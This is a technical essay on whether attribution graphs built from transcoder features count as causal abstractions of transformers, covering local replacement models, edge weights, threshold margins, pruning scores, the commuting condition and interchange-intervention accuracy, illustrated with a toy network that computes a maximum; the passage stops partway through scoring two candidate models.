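# Can an attribution graph count as a causal abstraction of a transformer?

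## What are attribution graphs and causal abstractions?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model produced one output on one prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the prompt, concepts active inside the model, and candidate next words, and its weighted arrows show how strongly each node influenced later ones. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the current form of these graphs in March 2025. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple account of causes and effects correctly describes a more complicated system. It grew out of general work on causality, and a group at Stanford began applying its ideas to neural networks around 2020.

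Attribution graphs and causal abstraction both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by the computations inside them. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, anyone with a copy of a network can already account for all its behaviour in terms of vectors, activation functions and weights. But people still need a shorter description that they can follow and that stays true of the network. An attribution graph is one candidate for such a description, and causal abstraction offers a standard for judging candidates.

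### Inside a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to compute a probability for every possible next token. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and each part adds its output to the token's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and at any point it is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier parts.

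Attention moves information between token positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, that determine how much to take from each earlier position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Normalization steps rescale the stream by dividing it by a quantity that depends on its current contents.

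Before the final softmax, a transformer is nonlinear only in its attention patterns, MLP neurons and normalization, so effects don't simply add there. The rest is addition and multiplication by fixed matrices.

A toy network has the same structure on a smaller scale. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, carries x2 straight through as a residual stream would, and adds the output of a single neuron, D = ReLU(x1 − x2). For inputs 5 and 3, the neuron outputs 2 and the network outputs 5. For inputs 3 and 5, the neuron outputs 0 and the network again outputs 5. The network's output, x2 + D, is always the larger of the two inputs, so we call this the maximum network.

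### Readable parts for unreadable ones

Explaining an MLP layer neuron by neuron usually works poorly, because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network to re-express the layer's activity as a long list of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features often match a concept that people can name. For instance, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) reports a feature in the small language model GPT-2 that responds most strongly to word pieces such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", and apparently detects European, mainly Polish, surnames.

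The best-known dictionary method, the sparse autoencoder, learns to reproduce a layer's activations. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP's output from its input x. It computes feature activations z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and then outputs W_dec z + b_dec. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature activates, and a decoder vector, which the transcoder adds to its output in proportion to the feature's activation. The training objective combines the squared prediction error with a penalty on total feature activation, which encourages accurate predictions with few active features.

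Earlier papers had proposed transcoders without exploring them. Dunefsky and colleagues trained them on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and, without knowing which feature came from which method, judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. They wanted findings that generalize across prompts. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a "Polish surname" feature switches on some later feature. Methods that measure influence one input at a time don't show whether an English surname would do the same on another prompt, or whether the later feature sometimes stays off when the Polish feature fires. With transcoders, the direct influence of one feature on another (leaving attention aside) is the product of the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the prompt, and a connection strength, which the weights fix for all prompts.

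*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) extended the idea to the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The team trained CLTs with up to 30 million features on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Replacing all the MLPs with the CLT gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model with the largest CLT matched the original's most likely next token on half of the test prompts. The team included only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

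Agreement on half the prompts is not enough to explain any given output, so the team builds a separate model for each prompt they study. This local replacement model keeps the transcoder features, freezes the attention patterns and normalization at their values on that prompt, and adds the transcoder's reconstruction errors back as constants. It then matches the underlying model exactly on that prompt. The match holds "only on the given input" (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026), because the corrections are computed from that input.

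The attribution graph represents this local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs, and error nodes, which represent what the features fail to reconstruct and have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. Each arrow represents the linear effect of one node on another. Raw graphs can have millions of arrows, so the team prunes them, then manually groups features that play the same role into supernodes.

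*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, gives an example. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, a "Dallas" supernode feeds a "Texas" supernode, which joins with "capital" to promote "say Austin". There is also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the team then tested the mechanism in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found on a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

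Lindsey and colleagues say they selected successful cases like that one, and they estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other groups have since rebuilt the method on open models, and a later paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread added a way to break down attention as well. The need for learned features in place of neurons is now in more doubt. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse-autoencoder features, and they trace circuits with neurons directly.

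### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal model is a set of variables, each of which gets its value from others by a fixed rule. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. One variable for each bulb records whether it is on, and a third records whether the room is light. The rule for the third is that the room is light if either bulb is on or daylight comes in.

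The model is causal because it covers interventions. Intervening on a variable means replacing its usual rule with a fixed value and leaving every other rule unchanged. Unscrewing bulb 1 sets its variable to "off" regardless of the switch, and the "or" rule then determines whether the room goes dark. A counterfactual applies an intervention to a situation that has already occurred. For example, last night bulb 1 was on, bulb 2 was off and there was no moon. If someone had unscrewed bulb 1, the room would have been dark. If bulb 2 had also been on, unscrewing bulb 1 would have left the room lit, even though bulb 1 would have been just as bright beforehand.

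A neural network is already a causal model in this sense, with its internal activations as variables and its arithmetic as rules. In the maximum network with inputs 5 and 3, forcing D to 0 changes the output from 5 to 3. Experimenters can make such changes to a real network exactly and as often as they like. Geiger and colleagues contrast this control with what is possible in the study of weather, brains and economies.

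### When a coarse model is true of a finer one

People often use coarse causal models, such as when they say that heating a sealed gas raises its pressure without tracking the molecules. But some coarse variables don't work as causes. Rubenstein and colleagues give total cholesterol as a historical example. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but trials that changed it through diet gave contradictory results. Rubenstein and colleagues cite the explanation that total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which harms the heart, and HDL, which protects it. Two diets can raise the total to the same level, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite effects on health. Setting total cholesterol to a given level therefore has no definite effect, so it fails as a causal variable even though it can be measured and may predict disease well in some population.

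To rule out such cases, we require two procedures to give the same result. The first is to intervene on the fine-grained system, let it run, and translate the result into coarse terms. The second is to translate the intervention into coarse terms and run the coarse model with it. If the results match for every intervention under consideration, the coarse model is true of the fine-grained system, and we can reason with the coarse model alone.

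Whether a coarse model counts as an abstraction of a finer one depends on which interventions are under consideration. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the members of each group respond alike to two campaign advertisements. A coarse model with the advertisements, the three group totals and the winner works well if the only interventions are running or pulling an advertisement. But it is unclear what forcing voter number 3 to vote yes would correspond to in this model, because it has no variables for individual voters.

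Their paper is partly a criticism of Rubenstein and colleagues, whose definition lets the modeller choose how to translate interventions separately from how to translate states. Beckers and Halpern argue that this freedom allows models that differ in important ways to count as versions of each other. They propose a series of stricter definitions. In the one they expect to be most useful, each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of fine-grained variables.

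### From elections to neural networks

At first, work on neural networks was ahead of the theory. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied BERT, an early transformer, on sentence pairs where one word is more general than its counterpart. "Dance" implies "move", but "not move" implies "not dance". A two-step algorithm solves the task: find the relation between the two words, then reverse it if the sentences contain "not". To test whether BERT did the same, they ran it on one example but replaced an internal vector with the corresponding vector from another example. If that vector encoded the relation between the words, BERT's answer should flip exactly when the two examples differed in that relation.

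They called the operation an interchange intervention and performed it on every pair of the 2,678 examples at one location, some seven million runs. BERT and the algorithm agreed on every pair within several subsets of examples, the largest with 98 members. That is far more than chance would give but still a small part of the dataset, which justifies the "partially" in their title. They also described the method as "not yet formally grounded".

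A year later, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) grounded interchange interventions in Beckers and Halpern's theory. Its example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores that sum at some location, and then adds z. To test this, researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the contents of that location with what it holds on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If such predictions hold for every pair of inputs, and likewise for the location that holds z, the two-step sum is an abstraction of the network. Trained models rarely match a hypothesis exactly, so researchers report the share of interchange interventions that produce the predicted output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes this as a graded measure of faithfulness.

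In the 2021 paper, Geiger, Lu and colleagues also criticized the attribution methods of that period, which gave each internal representation one number for its contribution to the output. They argued that one number cannot distinguish between representations with different causal roles. Attribution graphs avoid this form of the objection because their arrows show which features feed into which others. It is still an open question whether the roles in the graph match the roles in the network.

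### Where the two lines meet

Ameisen and colleagues call their replacement model "similar in spirit to past work on causal abstraction and proxy models", because that work also seeks a readable causal model that stays faithful to an opaque one. They note a difference in supervision. Causal abstraction typically starts from a task and a hypothesis about how the network solves it, as with the word relations in BERT, while transcoder features are learned without a specified task.

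The California swap also looks much like an interchange intervention, since it puts internal activity from one prompt into another and compares the result with a prediction. But an interchange intervention copies the values from the other run unchanged, and researchers repeat it over many pairs of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues instead raised and lowered the activity of hand-picked clusters, and some swaps needed stronger adjustments than others to change the answer.

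Ameisen and colleagues say that circuit research aims to find interpretable units whose connections hold on all inputs, and that their own work "falls short by only offering a locally valid attribution graph". They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is close to a function around one point but diverges from it elsewhere. They also note that identical activations on a prompt do not guarantee identical mechanisms. A later review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several laboratories describes the graphs as "execution traces". For example, a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y.

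Researchers build an attribution graph from a single prompt, and the graph matches the underlying model exactly only on that prompt. Causal abstraction, by contrast, concerns what happens when values change, usually across many inputs. Can such a graph still be a causal abstraction of the model?

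## What does an attribution graph say would happen if something changed?

Whether a simple model counts as a causal abstraction depends on what it implies about the effects of interventions. We therefore first need to know which interventions an attribution graph covers and what it implies about each. Every arrow in the graph describes the local replacement model, so both depend on how researchers build that model and which of its parts can change.

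### Building the local replacement model

Researchers run the underlying model once on the chosen prompt and record the attention patterns, the normalization denominators, and the input and output of every MLP layer. They then rebuild the network from these records.

Each transcoder replaces an MLP. Its output usually differs slightly from the MLP's, so the researchers add the difference back as a constant vector, one for each layer and token position. If the MLP wrote 10 in some direction and the transcoder writes 9, the constant adds the missing 1. It still adds 1 if someone later changes the activity upstream, even if the real MLP's output would then differ from the transcoder's by some other amount.

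The attention patterns also become constants. Computing the pattern is the only nonlinear part of an attention head. The head compares vectors to get scores, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies the vector at each earlier position by a fixed matrix, the OV matrix, and adds up the results using those weights. With the pattern frozen, the whole head is linear. For example, it might always multiply the vector at position 4 by the OV matrix and add 0.7 times the result at the current position.

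Only the denominator in normalization needs to be frozen, because subtracting a vector's mean is already linear. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which traces circuits in image generators, takes this approach.

These changes don't alter any activations on the original prompt. The only remaining nonlinear steps are the features' activation functions. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which outputs a feature's input if it exceeds a learned threshold and zero otherwise. They describe the resulting model as "a very large fully connected neural network", with one unit for each feature at each token position.

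### What an edge measures

Everything between two features in this network is linear, so a single number captures how strongly one feeds directly into the other. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s on this prompt and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection.

In the simplest case, the source feature s and the target feature t are at the same token position, with only the residual stream between them. The weight is then the dot product of s's decoder vector and t's encoder vector, which measures how much of what s writes lies in the direction t reads. Dunefsky and colleagues use this dot product as the fixed connection strength in their method.

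Information can also travel through attention heads. At each layer, the vector that s wrote either stays in the residual stream unchanged or passes through a head, which multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and by the frozen attention weight. A route from s to t is one sequence of such choices, and w(s→t) adds up the contributions of all routes:

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ Σ_p e_t · (M_p d_s,ℓ)

Here e_t is the target's encoder vector, d_s,ℓ is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, and M_p is the product of the matrices along route p. The formula sums over ℓ because a cross-layer transcoder feature writes at several layers. In practice, researchers compute all of the target's incoming edges with one backward pass from the target through the frozen network, instead of enumerating the routes.

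Part of w now depends on the prompt because the attention weights enter M_p. The frozen denominators also depend on the prompt. The same pair of features can therefore have a different weight in another prompt's graph, even if both features have the same activations there.

Routes that pass through a third feature don't count towards w. They appear in the graph as two edges in a row.

A feature's input, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges plus a constant from the bias terms:

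h_t = Σ_s A(s→t) + b_t

The sources are the earlier active features, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes. This is an identity in the local replacement model. The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* checks it on a toy network of eight layers with 96 features each and finds a largest discrepancy of about 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error.

The maximum network has no attention or normalization, and we can treat its neuron D as a perfect transcoder feature, so its attribution graph has no error nodes. At inputs (5, 3), the edges into D are +5 from x1 and −3 from x2, which sum to 2. The edges into the output are +3 from x2 and +2 from D, which sum to 5. Each edge supports a narrow counterfactual. If we cut the edge from x2 to D and leave everything else unchanged, D's input rises from 2 to 5.

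### From edges to counterfactuals

Suppose someone raises the activation of s by an amount δ. The input of t changes directly by δ · w(s→t). Any active features between s and t also change and pass the change on. The total effect on t is δ · T(s→t), where T multiplies the weights along each chain of active features from s to t and adds up the products.

An attribution graph gives the local replacement model's response to a change exactly, as long as the same features stay active. Mazur and colleagues state that, with the set of active features held fixed, this model is an affine function (linear plus a constant) of its inputs and feature activations.

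In the maximum network at (5, 3), x2 reaches the output directly with a weight of 1 and through D with a weight of −1 × 1. These cancel, so T is 0 for x2. The other input, x1, reaches the output only through D, and its T is 1. While D stays active, the whole graph reduces to "output = x1", which is correct for every pair of inputs where x1 is larger.

How far can we push before this fails? Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, uses the term "margin" for the distance that a feature's input must move before the feature switches on or off. With θ_j for the threshold of feature j, a change of δ in s is safe if

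|δ · T(s→j)| < |h_j − θ_j|

for every feature j downstream, including the inactive ones. Except in the rare case where a feature sits exactly on its threshold, some nonzero δ always satisfies this. The region in which the graph is exact therefore has a definite size, although a dictionary with millions of features gives many chances for one of them to sit close to its threshold. In the maximum network, D's margin is 2, so we can raise x2 from 3 to anything below 5.

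An attribution graph differs from a first-order Taylor approximation in two ways. The Taylor approximation of a curved function becomes at least slightly wrong as soon as we leave the chosen point, while the graph describes the local replacement model exactly until some feature crosses its threshold. The Taylor approximation matches the function's slope at that point, but the local replacement model matches only the underlying model's values, so the two models can respond differently to a change even though their activations were equal before it.

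Past the first threshold crossing, the prediction depends on how we read the graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes the ReLUs along with everything else, which makes the whole model linear around the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues still apply the thresholds. If x2 rises from 3 to 7 in the maximum network while x1 stays at 5, and D's gate is frozen open, D becomes 5 − 7 = −2 and the output is 7 − 2 = 5. But a ReLU can't output −2. If the threshold still applies, D stops at 0 and the output is 7, as in the real network.

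The live-gates reading is better, but to apply it we need each feature's threshold and bias, which the edges don't include.

### How often features cross their thresholds

The distinction between frozen and live gates would hardly matter if features rarely switched on or off. Li measured how often they do. He took pairs of sparse autoencoders trained on neighbouring layers of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, changed one feature at the earlier layer, and ran the real model to see which features changed at the next. These aren't transcoder graphs, so his numbers apply only loosely to graphs that are. But the edges have the same form, and Li's "standard graph" also assumes that the set of active features doesn't change.

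Most of his autoencoders use a TopK rule, which keeps only the 16 or 32 highest-scoring features out of 32,768 and sets the rest to zero. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases, and reducing it by a tenth did so in 19 to 25%. The features that entered or left accounted for most of the resulting change, because a feature that barely qualifies jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff value. The standard graph's median error on the main pair was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

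An autoencoder with an ordinary ReLU did much better, with a median error of 0.075. At least one feature still crossed zero in 69% of cases, but ReLU features rise gradually from zero, so the crossings made up only 5% of the change. The error a crossing causes therefore depends heavily on the activation function. JumpReLU has a jump like TopK's, though its features don't compete for a fixed number of places, and Li tested no pair that uses it.

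Li's "margin graph" addresses this by updating which features are active. It predicts the change in every feature at the next layer, including the unselected ones, and then applies the TopK rule again. This cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. The advantage disappeared when he removed all 16 active features at once, because the real layer responds nonlinearly to such a large change.

Errors also build up with depth. *One Nonlinearity Left* flips the sign of one early feature in its toy network and compares the graph's linear predictions with the true changes in later features' inputs. The cosine similarity was 0.997 after one layer, 0.796 after two and 0.483 after six. Freezing normalization in the true run barely reduced the error, so the post attributes about 95% of it to features crossing their thresholds, which about 20 of the 96 features in each layer did. Ameisen and colleagues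 instead suspect that frozen normalization causes the errors in the sizes of effects in their real models. The toy result doesn't settle the cause in real models, because the toy network has no attention and its features don't approximate an underlying transformer.

Researchers often use large interventions. Ameisen and colleagues report that they often have to set features to negative multiples of their original values before the output changes meaningfully. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) suggests that first-order attribution can be inaccurate for large interventions. When its experiments moved a feature by an amount scaled to that feature's largest observed activation, attribution got the direction of the effect right for nearly all pairs tested. At five times that amount, the real effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's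 size for most pairs.

### What the graph leaves out

These counterfactuals are all hypotheses about the underlying model, even within the region where they are exact for the local replacement model, and some changes can't appear in the graph at all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using attribution "to generate hypotheses rather than to certify a circuit", because attention patterns, gates and normalization may all change after an intervention.

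Changes in attention are the clearest case. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output and little else. The usual explanation for such completions is an induction head, an attention head that attends to whatever followed the current word the last time it appeared. Here it attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. If the first "Aunt" had been "Uncle", the head would probably attend to "Sally" less, but the graph keeps the attention pattern fixed, so it would still copy "Sally" at full strength.

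The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where 1945 is option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that fires on tokens following "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. If we swap the dates so that 1945 is option A, the frozen attention pattern still points to B. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many cases where this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

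Later work tries to account for attention too. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B with a separate type of node for attention, based on work by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. But an attention score depends on pairs of features, one at each of two positions, and then passes through a softmax. Explaining why a head attended somewhere on one prompt therefore doesn't show exactly where it would attend after a change.

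The default attribution graph also omits inactive features. In Haiku, features for known people suppress "can't answer" features. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are off, so the graph doesn't show that weakening the Jordan features might turn them on.

The maximum network has the same problem at inputs (2, 7). D's input is 2 − 7 = −5, so D is inactive and drops out of the graph, leaving one edge of +7 from x2 to the output. The network computes the maximum by the same rule at both inputs, but its graph at (5, 3) has four edges and reduces to "output = x1", while its graph at (2, 7) has one edge and reduces to "output = x2". Live gates don't help here, because the graph at (2, 7) doesn't include D's gate.

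| Graph made at | Change | Frozen gates | Live gates | Real network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | x2 from 3 to 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (5, 3) | x2 from 3 to 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| (2, 7) | x2 from 7 to 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (2, 7) | x1 from 2 to 9 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

A difference between two graphs is therefore weak evidence of a difference in mechanism. Li found something similar when he trained autoencoders on the same layers of Pythia-70M from different random starting points. He tried to rebuild one autoencoder's graph from another's, matching each feature to a mixture of the other's features. This recovered 85% of the graph (by squared size) using all of the second autoencoder's features, but only 47% using just its active ones. Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff.

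Researchers can add a chosen inactive feature back to the graph, because its input still splits exactly into contributions when the total is below the threshold. At (2, 7), D gets +2 from x1 and −7 from x2, so x1 would have to rise by more than 5 to switch it on. Choosing among tens of millions of inactive features is harder. Ameisen and colleagues compare pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented "Michael Batkin", and focus on the features that are active on at least one prompt in the pair.

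Finally, the graph holds its error terms constant. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Haiku has a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, so these constants account for a fair amount of the activity. On one prompt, an obfuscated request for malware, almost all the nodes on the obfuscated words were error nodes, and the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Even where the features explain most of the activity, an intervention on the model would change the real errors too.

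Li's paper shows how much this can matter. He inserted each graph's predicted feature activations into Pythia-70M, kept the reconstruction error from before the intervention, and ran the rest of the model. He then compared the predicted and actual effects of the intervention on the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with its subject. The margin graph predicted the features much better than the standard graph but predicted the output worse. Its average error was 0.285, against 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change at all. When one feature becomes active and another becomes inactive, the decoded activity shifts more than the model's own activity, and the reconstruction error absorbs the difference. Holding the error constant removes that correction. This was one task on one small model, but attribution graphs hold their error terms constant in the same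 way.

### Why the influence score predicts no outcome

Published graphs also go through pruning, which relies on a number that is easy to mistake for a causal effect. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge by its absolute value and rescale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then

B = A + A² + A³ + …

adds up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes. The sum is finite because edges only run forward through the model. A node's influence is the strength of its paths to the candidate outputs, weighted by the outputs' probabilities. By default, the team keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of total influence and the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

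Taking absolute values and rescaling both discard information needed to predict the effect of a change. Absolute values remove the distinction between promoting and suppressing, so two large edges that cancel each other count as two strong influences. Because rescaling removes the units, a score of 0.4 doesn't correspond to any particular change in the output. The score can still be useful for ranking, and Ameisen and colleagues found that it tracked the effects of removing features better than activation size or direct edges did.

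But the ranking can also be wrong. In the maximum network at (5, 3), D's incoming edges of +5 and −3 become shares of 5/8 and 3/8. The output's incoming edges, 3 from x2 and 2 from D, become 3/5 and 2/5. The influence of x1 is then 2/5 × 5/8 = 0.25, D's is 0.4, and x2's is 3/5 + 2/5 × 3/8 = 0.75. This ranks x2 first and x1 last, although x1 alone determines the output. Setting x2 to zero leaves the output at 5, while setting x1 to zero lowers it to 3. The original signed weights with a live gate give the correct output in both cases.

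## What does causal abstraction demand, and how is it measured?

The maximum network's attribution graph reduces to "output = x1" at (5, 3) and to "output = x2" at (2, 7). Someone who had seen only these two graphs might conclude that neuron D is a switch that makes the network copy x1 when D is on and x2 when D is off. Causal abstraction gives us a way to detect that this account is wrong about D, even though it gives the correct output for every pair of inputs.

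In the correct account, D holds the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, or zero if it doesn't, and the network adds this amount to x2. Both accounts are small causal models with one variable between the inputs and the output.

| | Positive-part model | Switch model |
|---|---|---|
| Middle variable | P = x1 − x2 if that is positive, otherwise 0 | S = "yes" if x1 ≥ x2, otherwise "no" |
| Output | x2 + P | x1 if S is "yes", x2 if S is "no" |

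### Which part stands for which

To test either model, we first have to match its variables to parts of the network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues call this matching an alignment. An alignment sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable and one for everything the high-level model ignores. It also gives each high-level variable a value map, which translates the activations of its group into a value of that variable.

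In the positive-part model, D stands for P, and the value map leaves the number unchanged. In the switch model, D stands for S, and the value map turns each number into "yes" or "no". A value map may leave some activations untranslated, but every value of the high-level variable must be the translation of at least one activation.

The groups are usually larger than one neuron. Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs true if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and false otherwise. Their high-level model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second pair matches. Four neurons in the first hidden layer represent the first variable, the other four represent the second, and the later hidden neurons go into the leftover group.

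Any alignment is a combination of dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. When we drop a variable, its causes become direct causes of the variables it affected. If we drop D from the maximum network, the output's rule becomes x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), which still gives 5 at (5, 3). Pruning an attribution graph instead removes a node along with its arrows, so without D the graph at (5, 3) would give 3.

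### The commuting condition

An alignment lets us translate both the state of the network and the interventions on it. Write τ for the translation of states and ω for the translation of interventions. The high-level model H is an abstraction of the underlying model L if, for every intervention i that we can translate,

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the underlying model under intervention i, and Solve gives the resulting values of all the variables. On the left we intervene and then translate, while on the right we translate first. This is called the commuting condition because both orders must give the same result. It applies to every variable in the high-level model, including those between input and output.

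For example, suppose we give the maximum network the inputs 5 and 3 but force D to 1. The network outputs 3 + 1 = 4. The same intervention sets P to 1 in the positive-part model, which also outputs 4. In the switch model, D = 1 must correspond to "yes", because D is positive only when x1 is larger, so the model outputs x1, which is 5. A single mismatch is enough to show that the switch model isn't an exact abstraction under this alignment.

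Geiger and colleagues call H a constructive abstraction of L when τ and ω both come from a single alignment. This rules out choosing ω independently of τ, which Beckers and Halpern objected to in the earlier definition. For example, if D = 1 means "yes", then forcing D to 1 has to mean forcing S to "yes".

The switch model fails because it treats D = 1 and D = 4 as the same. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) restate the condition in category theory and derive the rule that a value map may merge two values only if they have the same effect on downstream variables. D = 1 adds 1 to the output and D = 4 adds 4, so no yes/no variable can replace D.

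Geiger and colleagues use a network that computes the maximum of two numbers to illustrate how to build an abstraction step by step. Two of its neurons compute the positive parts of x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, a third computes x1 + x2, and the output is half the sum of the three. They drop the third neuron, merge the other two into one variable, and then reduce that variable to a yes/no switch for whether x1 ≥ x2. They describe the model at each step as a constructive abstraction of the one before. This is true of the last step if we intervene only on the inputs, but it can fail if we intervene on the merged neurons. Suppose the inputs are (5, 3) and we set those neurons to (1, 0), the values they would have on inputs (2, 1). The network outputs (1 + 0 + 5 + 3)/2 = 4.5, but the switch model outputs 5 because its switch is still at "yes".

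The commuting condition doesn't require the high-level model to be any simpler than the network. The positive-part model meets it easily because it only renames the network's parts, and every model is an abstraction of itself. Meeting the condition therefore doesn't show that an abstraction is short enough to be useful.

### Interchange interventions

We can check every value of D in a toy network, but not every setting of a vector in a language model. Most settings never occur on any text, and nobody knows how to translate them. For neural networks, *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests it may be more natural to consider only interventions that set variables to values the model produces.

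Interchange interventions meet this condition because they copy a group's activations from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. We make the same swap in the high-level model with the variable the group stands for, then compare the two models' outputs.

With (2, 4) as the base and (5, 3) as the source, D is 2 on the source. Putting this value into the base run gives 4 + 2 = 6, which is larger than either input. The positive-part model also gives 6. The switch model gives 2, the base's x1, because S is "yes" on the source.

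With interchange interventions, researchers also don't have to write the value maps by hand. For example, D is 2 and S is "yes" on the input (5, 3), so 2 must mean "yes". Geiger and colleagues note that the abstraction doesn't hold if two inputs give the same activations but different high-level values. This happens in the switch model, where D is 0 on both (3, 5) and (3, 3), but S is "no" on the first and "yes" on the second, so 0 would have to mean both "no" and "yes".

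We can also swap several groups at once, each from its own source. In the network that adds x, y and z, we could take x + y from one source, (4, 5, 6), and z from another, (7, 8, 9). The output should be 9 + 9 = 18, whatever the base. Swapping one group at a time can miss backup mechanisms. If a network stores three copies of a value and uses the majority value, changing any one copy has no effect. A hypothesis that the copies do nothing would pass every test that swaps one copy, but would fail when we change two copies to the same new value.

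The number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of sources. The hand-built shape network has only 81 possible inputs, but that gives 6,561 interchange interventions for each variable on its own and 531,441 for both variables together.

Path patching is a related test that targets individual arrows. It changes a variable's value for only one of the later variables that depend on it. For example, take (5, 3) as the base and compute D as if x2 were 1, but keep x2 at 3 when computing the output. D becomes 4 and the output becomes 3 + 4 = 7. The positive-part model also gives 7. In the switch model, S stays at "yes" and the output stays at 5.

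### Scoring the two models on 625 pairs

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the high-level model give the same output. With N inputs and one source per intervention,

IIA = (1/N²) · Σ_b Σ_s 1[ out_L(b, s) = out_H(b, s) ]

Here out_L(b, s) is the network's output on base b when the chosen group is set to its value on source s, and out_H(b, s) is the high-level model's output after the matching swap. The bracket is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If the two models' outputs are in different formats, we translate the network's output before comparing. With k sources, we sum over every combination of a base and k sources and divide by N^(k+1).

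Let x1 and x2 each take the values 1 to 5. This gives 25 inputs and 25 × 25 = 625 base–source pairs. After we patch D, the network outputs the base's x2 plus the source's D.

The positive-part model outputs the base's x2 plus the source's P. D and P are equal on every input, so the outputs agree on all 625 pairs and the IIA is 100%.

The switch model is right on all 25 ordinary inputs. We can sort the pairs by source to see how it does on the swaps.

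- On 10 sources, x1 is smaller than x2. D is 0 and S is "no", so both the network and the switch model output the base's x2. They agree on every base, which gives 10 × 25 = 250 pairs.
- On 5 sources, the inputs are equal. D is 0, so the network outputs the base's x2, but S is "yes", so the switch model outputs the base's x1. They agree only on the 5 bases whose own inputs are equal, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 pairs.
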